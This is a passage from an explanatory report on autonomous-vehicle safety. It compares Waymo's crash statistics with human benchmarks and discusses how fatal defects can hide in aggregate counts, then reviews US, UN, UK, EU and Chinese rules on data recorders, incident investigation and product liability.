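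### The record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in this table are approximate because they are calculated from Waymo's rounded figures.

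| Worst result of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, including death | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its advantage in injury crashes is largest in single-vehicle crashes (two instead of 72) and almost as large in crashes with other vehicles at junctions (15 instead of 404). It is smallest in rear-end crashes (88 instead of 169).

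### How Waymo calculates the human benchmark

Waymo takes human crashes from state police records and divides them by the miles that people drove in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Several choices then affect the result:

- **Location.** Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.
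- **Unreported crashes.** NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, but makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.
- **Vehicles instead of crashes.** If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles. Counting crashes would make human drivers look about twice as safe as they are in a comparison with a single fleet.

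Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, rather than 82.

Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. It needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and lists the severity as unknown if it cannot get one. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records also omit vehicles that weren't touched. The totals therefore don't cover deaths without contact, such as those that might follow a blocked ambulance.

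### Independent checks

In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the federal reports on automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. Only 22 per cent of the crashes met that test or might have met it. Waymo's rate of these more serious crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries or deaths was 81 per cent lower.

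Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, so it is weak evidence.

The choice of benchmark makes a big difference in San Francisco. Waymo assumes that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 1.27. Waymo weights its figure towards the dense streets its cars use and adds unreported crashes, whereas the IIHS figure is an average over the whole urban area. Against the IIHS figure, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be about 47 per cent lower, not 90 per cent. This comparison is harsh on Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never report. Waymo's rate is lower than both benchmarks, but the size of the difference is less certain.

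Waymo's injury figures are also lower because its cars are often empty. Nearly half of the Waymos in the crashes that IIHS counted had nobody inside. Of the crashes involving an empty Waymo, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when the car was occupied. Waymo replies that it has a similar advantage in airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is in the car.

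Insurance claims help check who was responsible for a crash, because they concern what a driver or company may have to pay. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent less frequent than for human drivers, and 90 per cent less frequent than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

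In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answers that we don't know. That now seems too sceptical for non-fatal crashes involving Waymo, since studies using police records, federal reports and insurance claims all suggest that its cars crash less often than human drivers. It is a fair answer for deaths, and for the companies that, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, keep their mileage private. Teoh and colleagues add that a fleet is not "safe" just because it does better than average human drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted.

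### Fatal crashes and fault

At least two people died in crashes involving driverless Waymos during the period that the company's figures cover, and another died soon afterwards.

On 19 January 2025 an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco with another car behind it. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, a speeding SUV ran into them and caused a six-car pileup that killed one person and injured five. The newsletter did not consider Waymo at fault, and Waymo's report to NHTSA gives its car's speed as 0 mph. Shaban of NBC Bay Area described the crash as the first fatal US collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

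On 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of an empty Waymo. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Boing Boing (2025) said the car had been turning right and giving way to a pedestrian. Less than a second after the first collision, another vehicle struck the motorcyclist and drove off, and police began searching for its driver.

The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. An SUV travelling at about 35 mph hit a man crossing the street and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo, according to EVwire. Waymo said its car had detected him about 150 feet ahead and begun to slow. Police said nobody was at fault.

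None of these accounts reports an official finding against Waymo, but a car can contribute to a death without being legally at fault. In San Francisco the software almost certainly made no difference, because a human driver would also have stopped at the light. The Tempe crash is less clear. Investigators would need the car's video and braking data to tell whether it slowed in a way a following rider would not expect. In Dallas they would need to know how hard the car braked and whether the first impact alone would have killed the man.

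Less severe crashes also tend to involve other people's mistakes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines federal reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and finds serious errors by other drivers in many of them. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo was probably the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes they reviewed and possibly in five more. But both analyses rely on descriptions that Waymo wrote. The crash totals avoid this problem because they include every crash, whoever caused it.

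### How many miles are enough to compare deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a dangerous fleet can go a long way without one. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare and independent events, shows how far. If a fleet averages *m* deaths over a certain distance, the chance that it has exactly *k* deaths is:

P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

The probability of no deaths is e^(−*m*), which falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 3. So if a fleet drives far enough for human drivers to have caused three deaths, and nobody dies, its death rate is probably lower than theirs, because a fleet that was no safer would have no deaths at most about one time in 20.

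In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied this reasoning to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher human death rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would reduce the requirement to about 224 million miles.

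Waymo had almost reached 275 million miles by June 2026, but its cars had been in fatal crashes, and each one increases the distance required. A national average is also a poor benchmark for city streets. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national average partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile.

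| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 135 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 580 million | 285 million |
| 3 | 710 million | 350 million |

At the local rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo was in only two, that suggests it is safer, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. If Waymo was in three, the chance of such a fleet having three or fewer is 15 per cent. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately, and includes them with serious injuries for now.

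A precise estimate would take far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent would require data on about 96 deaths, which at that rate means 8.8 billion miles.

Simulations can provide other evidence in the meantime. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but replaying human crashes cannot reveal a kind of crash that only software would cause.

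*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list of safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock's method ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. It favors asking how much safe driving adds to the confidence engineers already had from design and testing. This approach is more realistic, but the answer depends heavily on how confident they were to begin with.

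### What a death count can miss

The same formula shows how slowly a count of deaths would reveal a dangerous fleet. If human drivers would have caused six deaths over the distance the fleet has driven, the regulator would have to wait for 11 before the fleet's total counted as a significant excess. By the usual standard, chance alone must produce a total that high less than 5 per cent of the time, and a fleet no worse than human drivers has an 8 per cent chance of reaching ten.

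| Fleet's true death rate | Average number of deaths | Chance of reaching 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 6 | 4% |
| 50% higher | 9 | 29% |
| Twice as high | 12 | 65% |
| Three times as high | 18 | 97% |

A fleet 50 per cent more dangerous than human drivers would therefore go undetected about seven times in ten. If it drove ten times as far, the chance of detecting the danger would rise to about 96 per cent, but by then the fleet would have caused about 30 extra deaths.

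Injuries can reveal a problem sooner than deaths because there are more of them. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Even allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate is unlikely to be more than about 13 per cent of the human rate. Even without knowing what caused each crash, we can therefore rule out that Waymo's software is causing dozens of serious collisions that police have blamed on other people, unless crashes are missing from the data.

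A fleet can reduce total deaths and still kill people in a new way. Suppose it replaces human drivers who would have killed 60 people and prevents 50 of those deaths, but a software fault kills five people in a way that human drivers never would. The fleet's total is 15, which is 75 per cent lower, and the total alone doesn't reveal the fault. Taking the cars off the road would probably lead to more deaths, but people would also keep dying from the fault unless somebody noticed it and the company fixed it.

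Sorting crashes by how they happened makes an unusual pattern of deaths easier to notice. Suppose human drivers would be expected to cause 0.1 deaths of a particular kind over the distance a fleet has driven, and the fleet has had two. The probability of at least two such deaths by chance is about one in 200, even though two extra deaths would barely change the total.

Sorting can also produce false alarms. An analyst who checks 100 such categories has about a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one false alarm of this size. A cluster is therefore a reason to examine the cars' logs or wait for new data, not proof of a defect.

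*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types reported to NHTSA by all companies with automated-driving crashes against that of human drivers. This comparison doesn't require mileage, but it can't show whether a type has become more common per mile. In Waymo's data, front-to-rear crashes make up 48 per cent of injury crashes, against about 17 per cent in the human benchmark. Waymo has about half as many of these crashes per mile as human drivers, but their share is larger because it has reduced the other kinds even more. The shares alone could therefore lead someone to suspect a braking fault.

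### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) cars shows how crashes caused by a defect can look like ordinary crashes. The switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a bump in the road could move it out of the "run" position. This shut off the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. The driver might then lose control and hit a tree without a working airbag.

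These crashes happened years apart in different states, and each had a plausible explanation, such as speed, drinking, a wet road or an unfastened seat belt. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a crash that killed two teenagers worked out that the switch had moved and that this might explain why the airbags had not deployed. The same year, NHTSA staff considered a wider investigation of airbag failures in these cars, but the agency saw no clear trend and did not open one.

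The pattern became even harder to find in 2006, when a GM engineer approved a stiffer switch but kept the old part number. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM later hired to investigate, found that this had misled the company's own staff for years. They could see that the problem affected older cars more than newer ones, but GM's records listed the same switch for both. An engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, discovered the change by taking old and new switches apart and comparing them.

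GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014 because of a faulty ignition switch. It had first linked 13 deaths to the defect, but its compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, eventually accepted claims for 124. These were compensation decisions, not court findings, and the fund had to judge many old crashes from incomplete evidence. It rejected claims if the airbags had deployed, because the switch must then have been on.

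Death totals would have been little help. If each of the 2.6 million cars covered 12,000 miles a year, analysts would expect roughly 340 deaths a year at the US average rate. Spread over a decade, the 124 deaths add about 12 a year, but chance alone commonly moves a yearly total of that size up or down by 18. Adding up several years would reduce the effect of chance, but analysts would still need to know, to within a few per cent, how many deaths to expect in small, cheap cars, often with young drivers. They could have found the pattern more easily by looking only at frontal crashes in which the airbags failed to deploy.

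### Software changes and school buses

A software update can cause the same confusion as GM's unchanged part number. If a company changes how its cars brake but keeps the same version name, investigators may group crashes that had different causes, or replay a crash with the wrong version. The federal report on the Tempe motorcycle death, published by NHTSA (2025), lists the software as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10". Such a label helps investigators only if the company updates it every time it changes how the cars drive.

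Waymo's published comparison combines all its software versions, on the grounds that dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics and that researchers have long combined data this way when studying features such as automatic braking. Both points are true, but the combined figures could hide a bad update. Suppose one version drives 10 million miles with three times the death rate of human drivers. It would cause about 0.7 deaths on average, with about an even chance of causing none. Injury crashes would be a better warning, because Waymo's cars normally have about seven over that distance, but even a doubling might take time to detect.

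In one respect, software is easier to investigate than a switch. A company can record exactly which version each car was running, so nobody has to take apart old cars to discover that something changed. An update also reaches many cars quickly, which makes it easier to compare crashes before and after. Outsiders can make that comparison only if they know when the update happened.

Waymo's problem with school buses shows how sorting incidents can reveal a fault that crash totals miss. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that by November 2025, Austin school district officials had recorded 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing stopped buses since the start of the school year. An analyst told KQED that the Waymos were not entirely at fault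 in all of them. Injury statistics would not have revealed the pattern unless a car had hit a child.

In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update the software responsible, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. But on 12 January 2026 another Waymo passed a stopped bus in Austin. The NTSB found that the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, after a remote assistant in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt. Five other vehicles passed the bus. The incident looked like the earlier ones from outside, but a human answer contributed to it, so another software update alone might not have prevented it.

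## Rules for recorders, independent investigators and access to evidence

The NTSB learned of the remote assistant's part in the January 2026 school-bus incident because it chose to investigate and could find out how the assistant had answered. After other incidents, the machine may have kept no useful record, there may be no independent investigation, or a company may hold evidence that the family cannot get. Lawmakers are addressing these problems with separate rules, most of which had not taken effect by early December 2026.

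### What recorders must store

The US rule on event data recorders sets out what a recorder must save, but carmakers install the recorders voluntarily. According to NHTSA, the rule covers light vehicles that weigh up to 3,855 kg fully loaded, so it does not apply to heavy lorries.

The planned change from five seconds of data to 20 would increase the number of speed readings from about ten to 200. In a crash like the one on Interstate 4, the longer record could show how the car slowed down and whether the driver had pressed the brake, but the recorder still would not be required to record whether the software was on.

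NHTSA first gave carmakers until September 2027 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an SAE International committee and the US arm of the carmaker Stellantis then petitioned for changes, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The testing company TÜV Rheinland reports the new timetable in its bulletin *USA*. A quarter of a manufacturer's vehicles must comply in the year from September 2028, half in the next year, three-quarters in the year after that, and all from September 2031. Some buyers could therefore get a new car with a five-second recorder as late as August 2031.

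The United Nations has gone further for automated driving systems, though not for driver assistance. In June 2026 it adopted rules that require these vehicles to carry a data storage system for automated driving, which must make safety-relevant data available to the authorities, according to UN News (2026). UN Regulation 185 is the version for countries that approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The other version, Global Technical Regulation 26, is also open to countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) gave early 2027 as the date the UN regulation was expected to come into force. Other countries must first write the rules into their own law, as the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* notes of Canada.

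An older UN rule, Regulation 157, requires a simpler storage system in cars with automated lane keeping. It records when the lane keeping system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use these records to determine whether the car or the driver was in control, but not why the car did what it did.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April proposal, which the UN's working group on recorders had agreed, to make images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. In the Tempe crash, such images would have covered everything from the first detection of Elaine Herzberg, but only the software's own output or a replay could have shown that the software kept reclassifying her.

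Bennett Jones notes that the UN rules also bar automated driving systems from relying on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. The software in the car therefore stays the same until the company updates it, which should make replays more reliable.

CLEPA, the European association of car suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that requiring companies to keep excessive or non-essential data would needlessly inflate cloud storage costs. That is a fair objection to keeping everything a fleet records, but a much weaker one to keeping short clips, since 14 seconds of video at two megabits a second takes only 3.5 megabytes per camera.

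Regulators also need different data for safety monitoring than for incident investigation. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes the UN working group's task as defining data for both. A regulator monitoring a fleet can learn a lot from a few facts about every car, but investigating an incident requires detailed data about a single car.

In March 2026 the UN group had not settled whether crash recorders need fire-resistant storage, according to GlobalAutoRegs, although fire has already destroyed evidence in cases such as the 2021 crash in Spring, Texas. The group also postponed deciding whether automated vehicles need a conventional crash recorder as well as the new storage system. Guidance on interpreting the UN rules was still in draft in November, according to Newly Possible's wiki *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

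China's standard for automated driving recorders, *GB 44497-2024* (2024), took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026. Its consultation draft, *Intelligent and connected vehicle*, sets requirements for two types of recorder, including how they store data, how investigators can read it and how well the unit survives a crash. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that a standard for driver assistance, which also covers data recording, will apply from 1 January 2027. This matters because driver assistance, not automated driving, was engaged in all the fatal Tesla crashes that Electrek matched to federal reports.

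| Rule | What the recorder stores | Status in early December 2026 | Would it show why the system acted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder rule | Speed, pedals and restraints, for five seconds and later 20 | In force; longer recording phased in from 2028 to 2031 | No, and it need not show that the system was on |
| UN Regulation 157 | Times at which control changed and emergency manoeuvres began | In force | No, but it would show who was driving |
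| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Safety-relevant data, with images around a triggering event | Adopted; UN regulation expected in force in early 2027 | Partly, because images show the scene but not how the software interpreted it |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | Data on the vehicle, the driving system, the driver and the surroundings | In force | Partly, depending on how much of the software's reasoning the maker's system outputs |
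| China's driver-assistance standard | Data on driver assistance | Applies from January 2027 | Perhaps, depending on the same thing |

All these rules are for road vehicles. No equivalent rule requires a home robot to carry a recorder, and the ethical black box remains a proposal.

### Britain's no-blame inspectors

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles in Great Britain. The inspectors must find out what caused an incident and reduce the risk of another, but not establish blame or liability. Their reports may not express an opinion on blame, but may contain findings from which a reader could infer it, such as that a company skipped a test.

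Inspectors will have strong powers to get evidence:

- They can require anyone to hand over information or to leave evidence untouched.
- They can search premises and examine computers there, normally with a warrant. They can take an item away only if copying or photographing it would not be enough.
- They can require the police to share evidence, and to let them interview a witness before anyone else does, even if that witness is a suspect.

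Anyone who obstructs them or knowingly misleads them could go to prison for up to two years.

The Act covers any incident that harmed or could have harmed someone and that arose from the presence of an authorised automated vehicle on a road. No collision is required, so inspectors could probably investigate a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the UK government's December 2025 call for evidence, adds that inspectors could examine near misses and look for patterns across many incidents, and that they need not presume the vehicle was at fault before investigating.

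However, the inspectors can investigate only vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves. This excludes cars using driver assistance, so the police would still handle a death like those in Clute or Batavia.

Inspectors also need to be told when an incident happens. The government expects the operator of a driverless vehicle to notify the regulator. If the vehicle has a "user-in-charge", a person who can take over when asked, that person must report the incident to the police. A user-in-charge who has died cannot do this, but the Act also allows the government to require police forces to report incidents to the inspectors.

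### What companies must disclose

The Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The UK Parliament gave the transport secretary power to set rules on what data these companies must collect and share, and to demand specific information or interviews with staff.

A company that gives false information relevant to safety, or fails to provide required information, commits a crime. So does anyone who destroys or alters such information to keep it from the government. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if somebody dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident the information would have warned about. Suppose a company conceals test results showing that its cars fail to detect stationary vehicles at night, and one of its cars then kills someone because of this fault. Prosecutors would not have to show that the company intended harm, but the company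 could defend itself by proving that the concealment no longer had a significant effect on the risk.

A company can also avoid conviction for supplying false information, or failing to supply any, if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. In a dispute like the one over Tesla's missing Key Largo file, a court would therefore consider how carefully the company had searched, and a negligent search might not meet that standard. The Act would not cover Autopilot, because it is driver assistance.

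The Act also extends the existing offence of tampering with a vehicle to cover its driving software and stored data. If a car's software does not match the maker's copy, investigators would have a clear offence to investigate, but they would still have to find out who changed the software.

### Progress towards implementation

Neither the inspectors' powers nor the companies' data duties were in force in the summer of 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* reports that most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) adds that operators could apply a week later to join a pilot scheme, and that the first passenger services were due before the end of the year. Passengers may therefore be riding in these vehicles before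 there are inspectors to investigate a death in one.

By late July the government had not responded to the evidence it had collected on how investigations should work. It still has to consult on the main regulations, according to a list published by PACTS, a British transport safety organisation. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* forecasts full implementation in the second half of 2027.

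A related rule takes effect sooner, on 7 January 2027. It bars companies from using words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a vehicle in the UK unless the government has listed or authorised the vehicle as able to drive itself. This might reduce the number of drivers who trust driver assistance too much.

### Aviation, the NTSB and the choice of cases

Britain is modelling its inspectors on its investigation branches for air, sea and rail accidents. In aviation, an international agreement requires the country where an airliner crashes to investigate, even if nobody suspects the aircraft. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent future accidents. Large aircraft carry flight recorders, and the manufacturer's engineers normally assist the investigators, who remain in charge.

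American law requires the NTSB to investigate civil aircraft accidents but lets it choose which road crashes to examine. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, too many for the agency to look closely at every death.

Selection works well when a crash is obviously unusual, as in Tempe, but investigators are unlikely to select one that looks ordinary. The NTSB heard about the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash only by chance.

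Investigators could reduce this problem without fully investigating every road death. They could first check whether automation was on in each fatal crash involving a car that has it, and preserve the data if it was. They could then fully investigate a smaller number of crashes, including some that seem ordinary. The initial check would cost far less than a full investigation, and it would also rule out the software as a cause when records show it was off.

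### Cost and conflict with criminal inquiries

Investigations need specialists in software, vehicle data and human behaviour, which makes them expensive. The British government says inspectors will not have to investigate every incident and should avoid asking companies for data that another regulator already has. The Act also allows regulations requiring others to pay some of the inspectors' expenses. If companies pay, the cost falls on those who profit from the vehicles, but inspectors would need protection from any pressure by the companies funding them.

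The conflict with criminal inquiries is harder to resolve. Police may worry that a suspect who talks to an inspector first will have time to prepare a story, or that inspectors will damage evidence needed for a trial. A published finding might also influence a jury. Inspectors worry that engineers and operators will say nothing if their answers could send them to prison.

The government's answer is to separate investigation from enforcement. A different regulator will decide whether to penalise a company, and a "data-sharing firewall" will stop that regulator from getting evidence from the inspectors. The regulator and the inspectors are each expected to collect their own evidence. The Act also makes it an offence for inspectors to disclose information without authority, and lets the government limit inspectors' powers over the police.

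Police and inspectors can gather documents and conduct interviews separately, but there may be only one damaged computer from the car. Switching such a computer on can destroy evidence, as the Key Largo case showed. The two groups would need to agree on who makes the forensic copy, and then both work from it.

The case for confidentiality is also much stronger for what people say than for what machines record. An operator might refuse to speak without protection, but a car's log will be the same whether or not a court sees it. If inspectors cannot share the log, a bereaved family may have to fight the company for evidence that a public body already holds. The government has not decided yet when courts may see material that inspectors collect. According to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, it is also considering wider access for insurers, while makers want the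 sharing to be proportionate.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, is meant to make it easier for injured people and bereaved families to prove a claim. It replaces a 1985 law and covers both cars and home robots. As under the old law, a family has to prove that the product was defective, that somebody was harmed and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

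Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the directive to cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, though many summaries still give the date as after 9 December. The correction closed a one-day gap, because the old law covers only products sold before 9 December. A robot or car already on the market stays under the old law.

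The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or separately. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a failure to provide security updates can also count as a defect, and a company cannot exclude its liability by contract. A maker that controls its product's updates cannot avoid liability just because a bad update arrived after the sale.

The biggest change for hidden causes concerns evidence. If a claimant presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

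- The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use.

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If the technology is so complex that the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving the case even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

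### The robot on the stairs, in court

Consider again the invented case of the 82-year-old man who tripped over a laundry basket that his robot had left on the top step. Suppose he lived in an EU country and bought the robot in 2027. His daughter's claim could go like this:

1. She sues the maker. If the maker is outside the EU, she can also sue the company that imported the robot. The developer of its software may be liable too.
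2. She shows that her claim is plausible. She has a photograph of the basket on the stairs, a phone app that lists "take laundry upstairs" among that evening's tasks, and a medical report on his head injury.
3. She asks for the robot's position log and camera images, the instruction it received, its software version, and any reports of robots leaving things on stairs.
4. The court orders the maker to disclose what is relevant, perhaps keeping details of the software's design confidential.
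5. The court decides whether the robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect. A robot sold for use in homes with stairs should probably not leave a basket where someone will step.
6. The court decides whether the basket caused the fall. Tripping is a typical result of an object on the stairs, so the court would presume that it did unless the maker showed otherwise.

The result depends heavily on what happened to the log.

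| After the court's order | Effect on the case | How the maker could still win |
|---|---|---|
| The maker discloses a log showing that the robot chose the top step | The daughter has direct evidence of the behaviour | Show that the man later moved the basket, or had a stroke before he fell |
| The maker refuses to disclose a log that it has | The court presumes a defect | Show that the robot was not defective, or that something else caused the fall |
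| The robot overwrote the log before anyone asked for it | The court may presume a defect or a causal link, but only if the daughter shows that it is likely | Point out that nothing shows who put the basket there |
| The maker discloses everything, but nobody can explain why the neural network chose the top step | The daughter can rely on the rule for complex technology | Show that the man told the robot to leave it there |

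The main weakness is in the third row. A company has to disclose only the evidence it has, and the directive does not require a robot to record anything or keep its records. A maker that saves very little may therefore be better off than one that saves a lot and has to hand it over. But a maker with no log cannot use one to show that the man moved the basket himself.

Unlike the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case, the daughter would not have to prove that the maker meant to withhold the data, because the presumption depends on whether the maker disclosed it.

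The daughter has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*. If she first learned of the robot's role from a recall in 2031, she could probably still bring a claim.

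### Companies' objections

Reed Smith, which advises businesses, warns that the presumptions lower the barriers for claimants and increase the risk of litigation. Companies can argue that a presumption might make them pay for harm they did not cause, and that disclosure could expose trade secrets even if a court tries to keep them confidential.

Courts could wrongly blame home robots for falls. Old people often fall, and many will soon own a robot. If a court accepted that a robot was defective because it sometimes left things on the floor, the presumption of causation could let a claim succeed even when the robot had nothing to do with the fall. To guard against this, the claimant must first present facts that make the case plausible, and owning a robot should not be enough. The maker can also defend itself with a good log, which gives it a reason to keep one.

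The secrecy objection is weaker, because a court can restrict who sees a document and a record of where a robot put a basket reveals little about how its software works.

### The AI Act's duty to report deaths

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the maker of a "high-risk" AI system to report serious incidents to the national authorities, whereas a lawsuit can help only if the family suspects the machine. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death, which could cover a home robot leaving a basket on the stairs. After a death, the maker must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and no later than ten days after it learns of the incident. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

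The duty has large gaps. It does not apply to cars, which come under the EU's separate law on vehicle approval. A home robot would generally count as high-risk only if product-safety law required an outside body to assess it. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The duty also depends on the maker learning of the death.

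### The sealed Dutch file on Tesla

A regulator examines a machine's dangers before approving it, and the regulator's reasoning can help investigators if the machine later causes harm. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under UN Regulation 171 after an 18-month assessment that included 1.6 million kilometres of driving data from European roads. The RDW kept its safety reasoning secret at Tesla's request.

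Investigators would want to see that reasoning if the approved system stopped a car in a live lane because the driver was unresponsive, and a lorry then hit it. The file might show whether the RDW had considered that danger, what tests it had seen and why it accepted the risk. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator had accepted the risk of such a death or nobody had foreseen it.

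Tesla has a legitimate interest in keeping its source code and detailed test methods from competitors, but that does not justify withholding all of a public authority's reasoning. The RDW could publish the hazards it considered, the results the system had to achieve and the risks that remained, without revealing how the software works.

The secrecy affects more than one country, because other EU members can recognise the Dutch approval. The Next Web reported that an EU-wide vote was due in October, needing support from 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the population. The site objected that almost nobody outside the RDW had been allowed to read the evidence. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) reported that in mid-November Tesla was still seeking wider approval in the EU and the UK, and that in Europe it had renamed the system Tesla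 Assisted Driving.

A family could get some of the same evidence from Tesla. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court could order the company to disclose its safety analysis, but only after someone had been harmed and a claimant had made a plausible case. The court could still keep the documents from the public.
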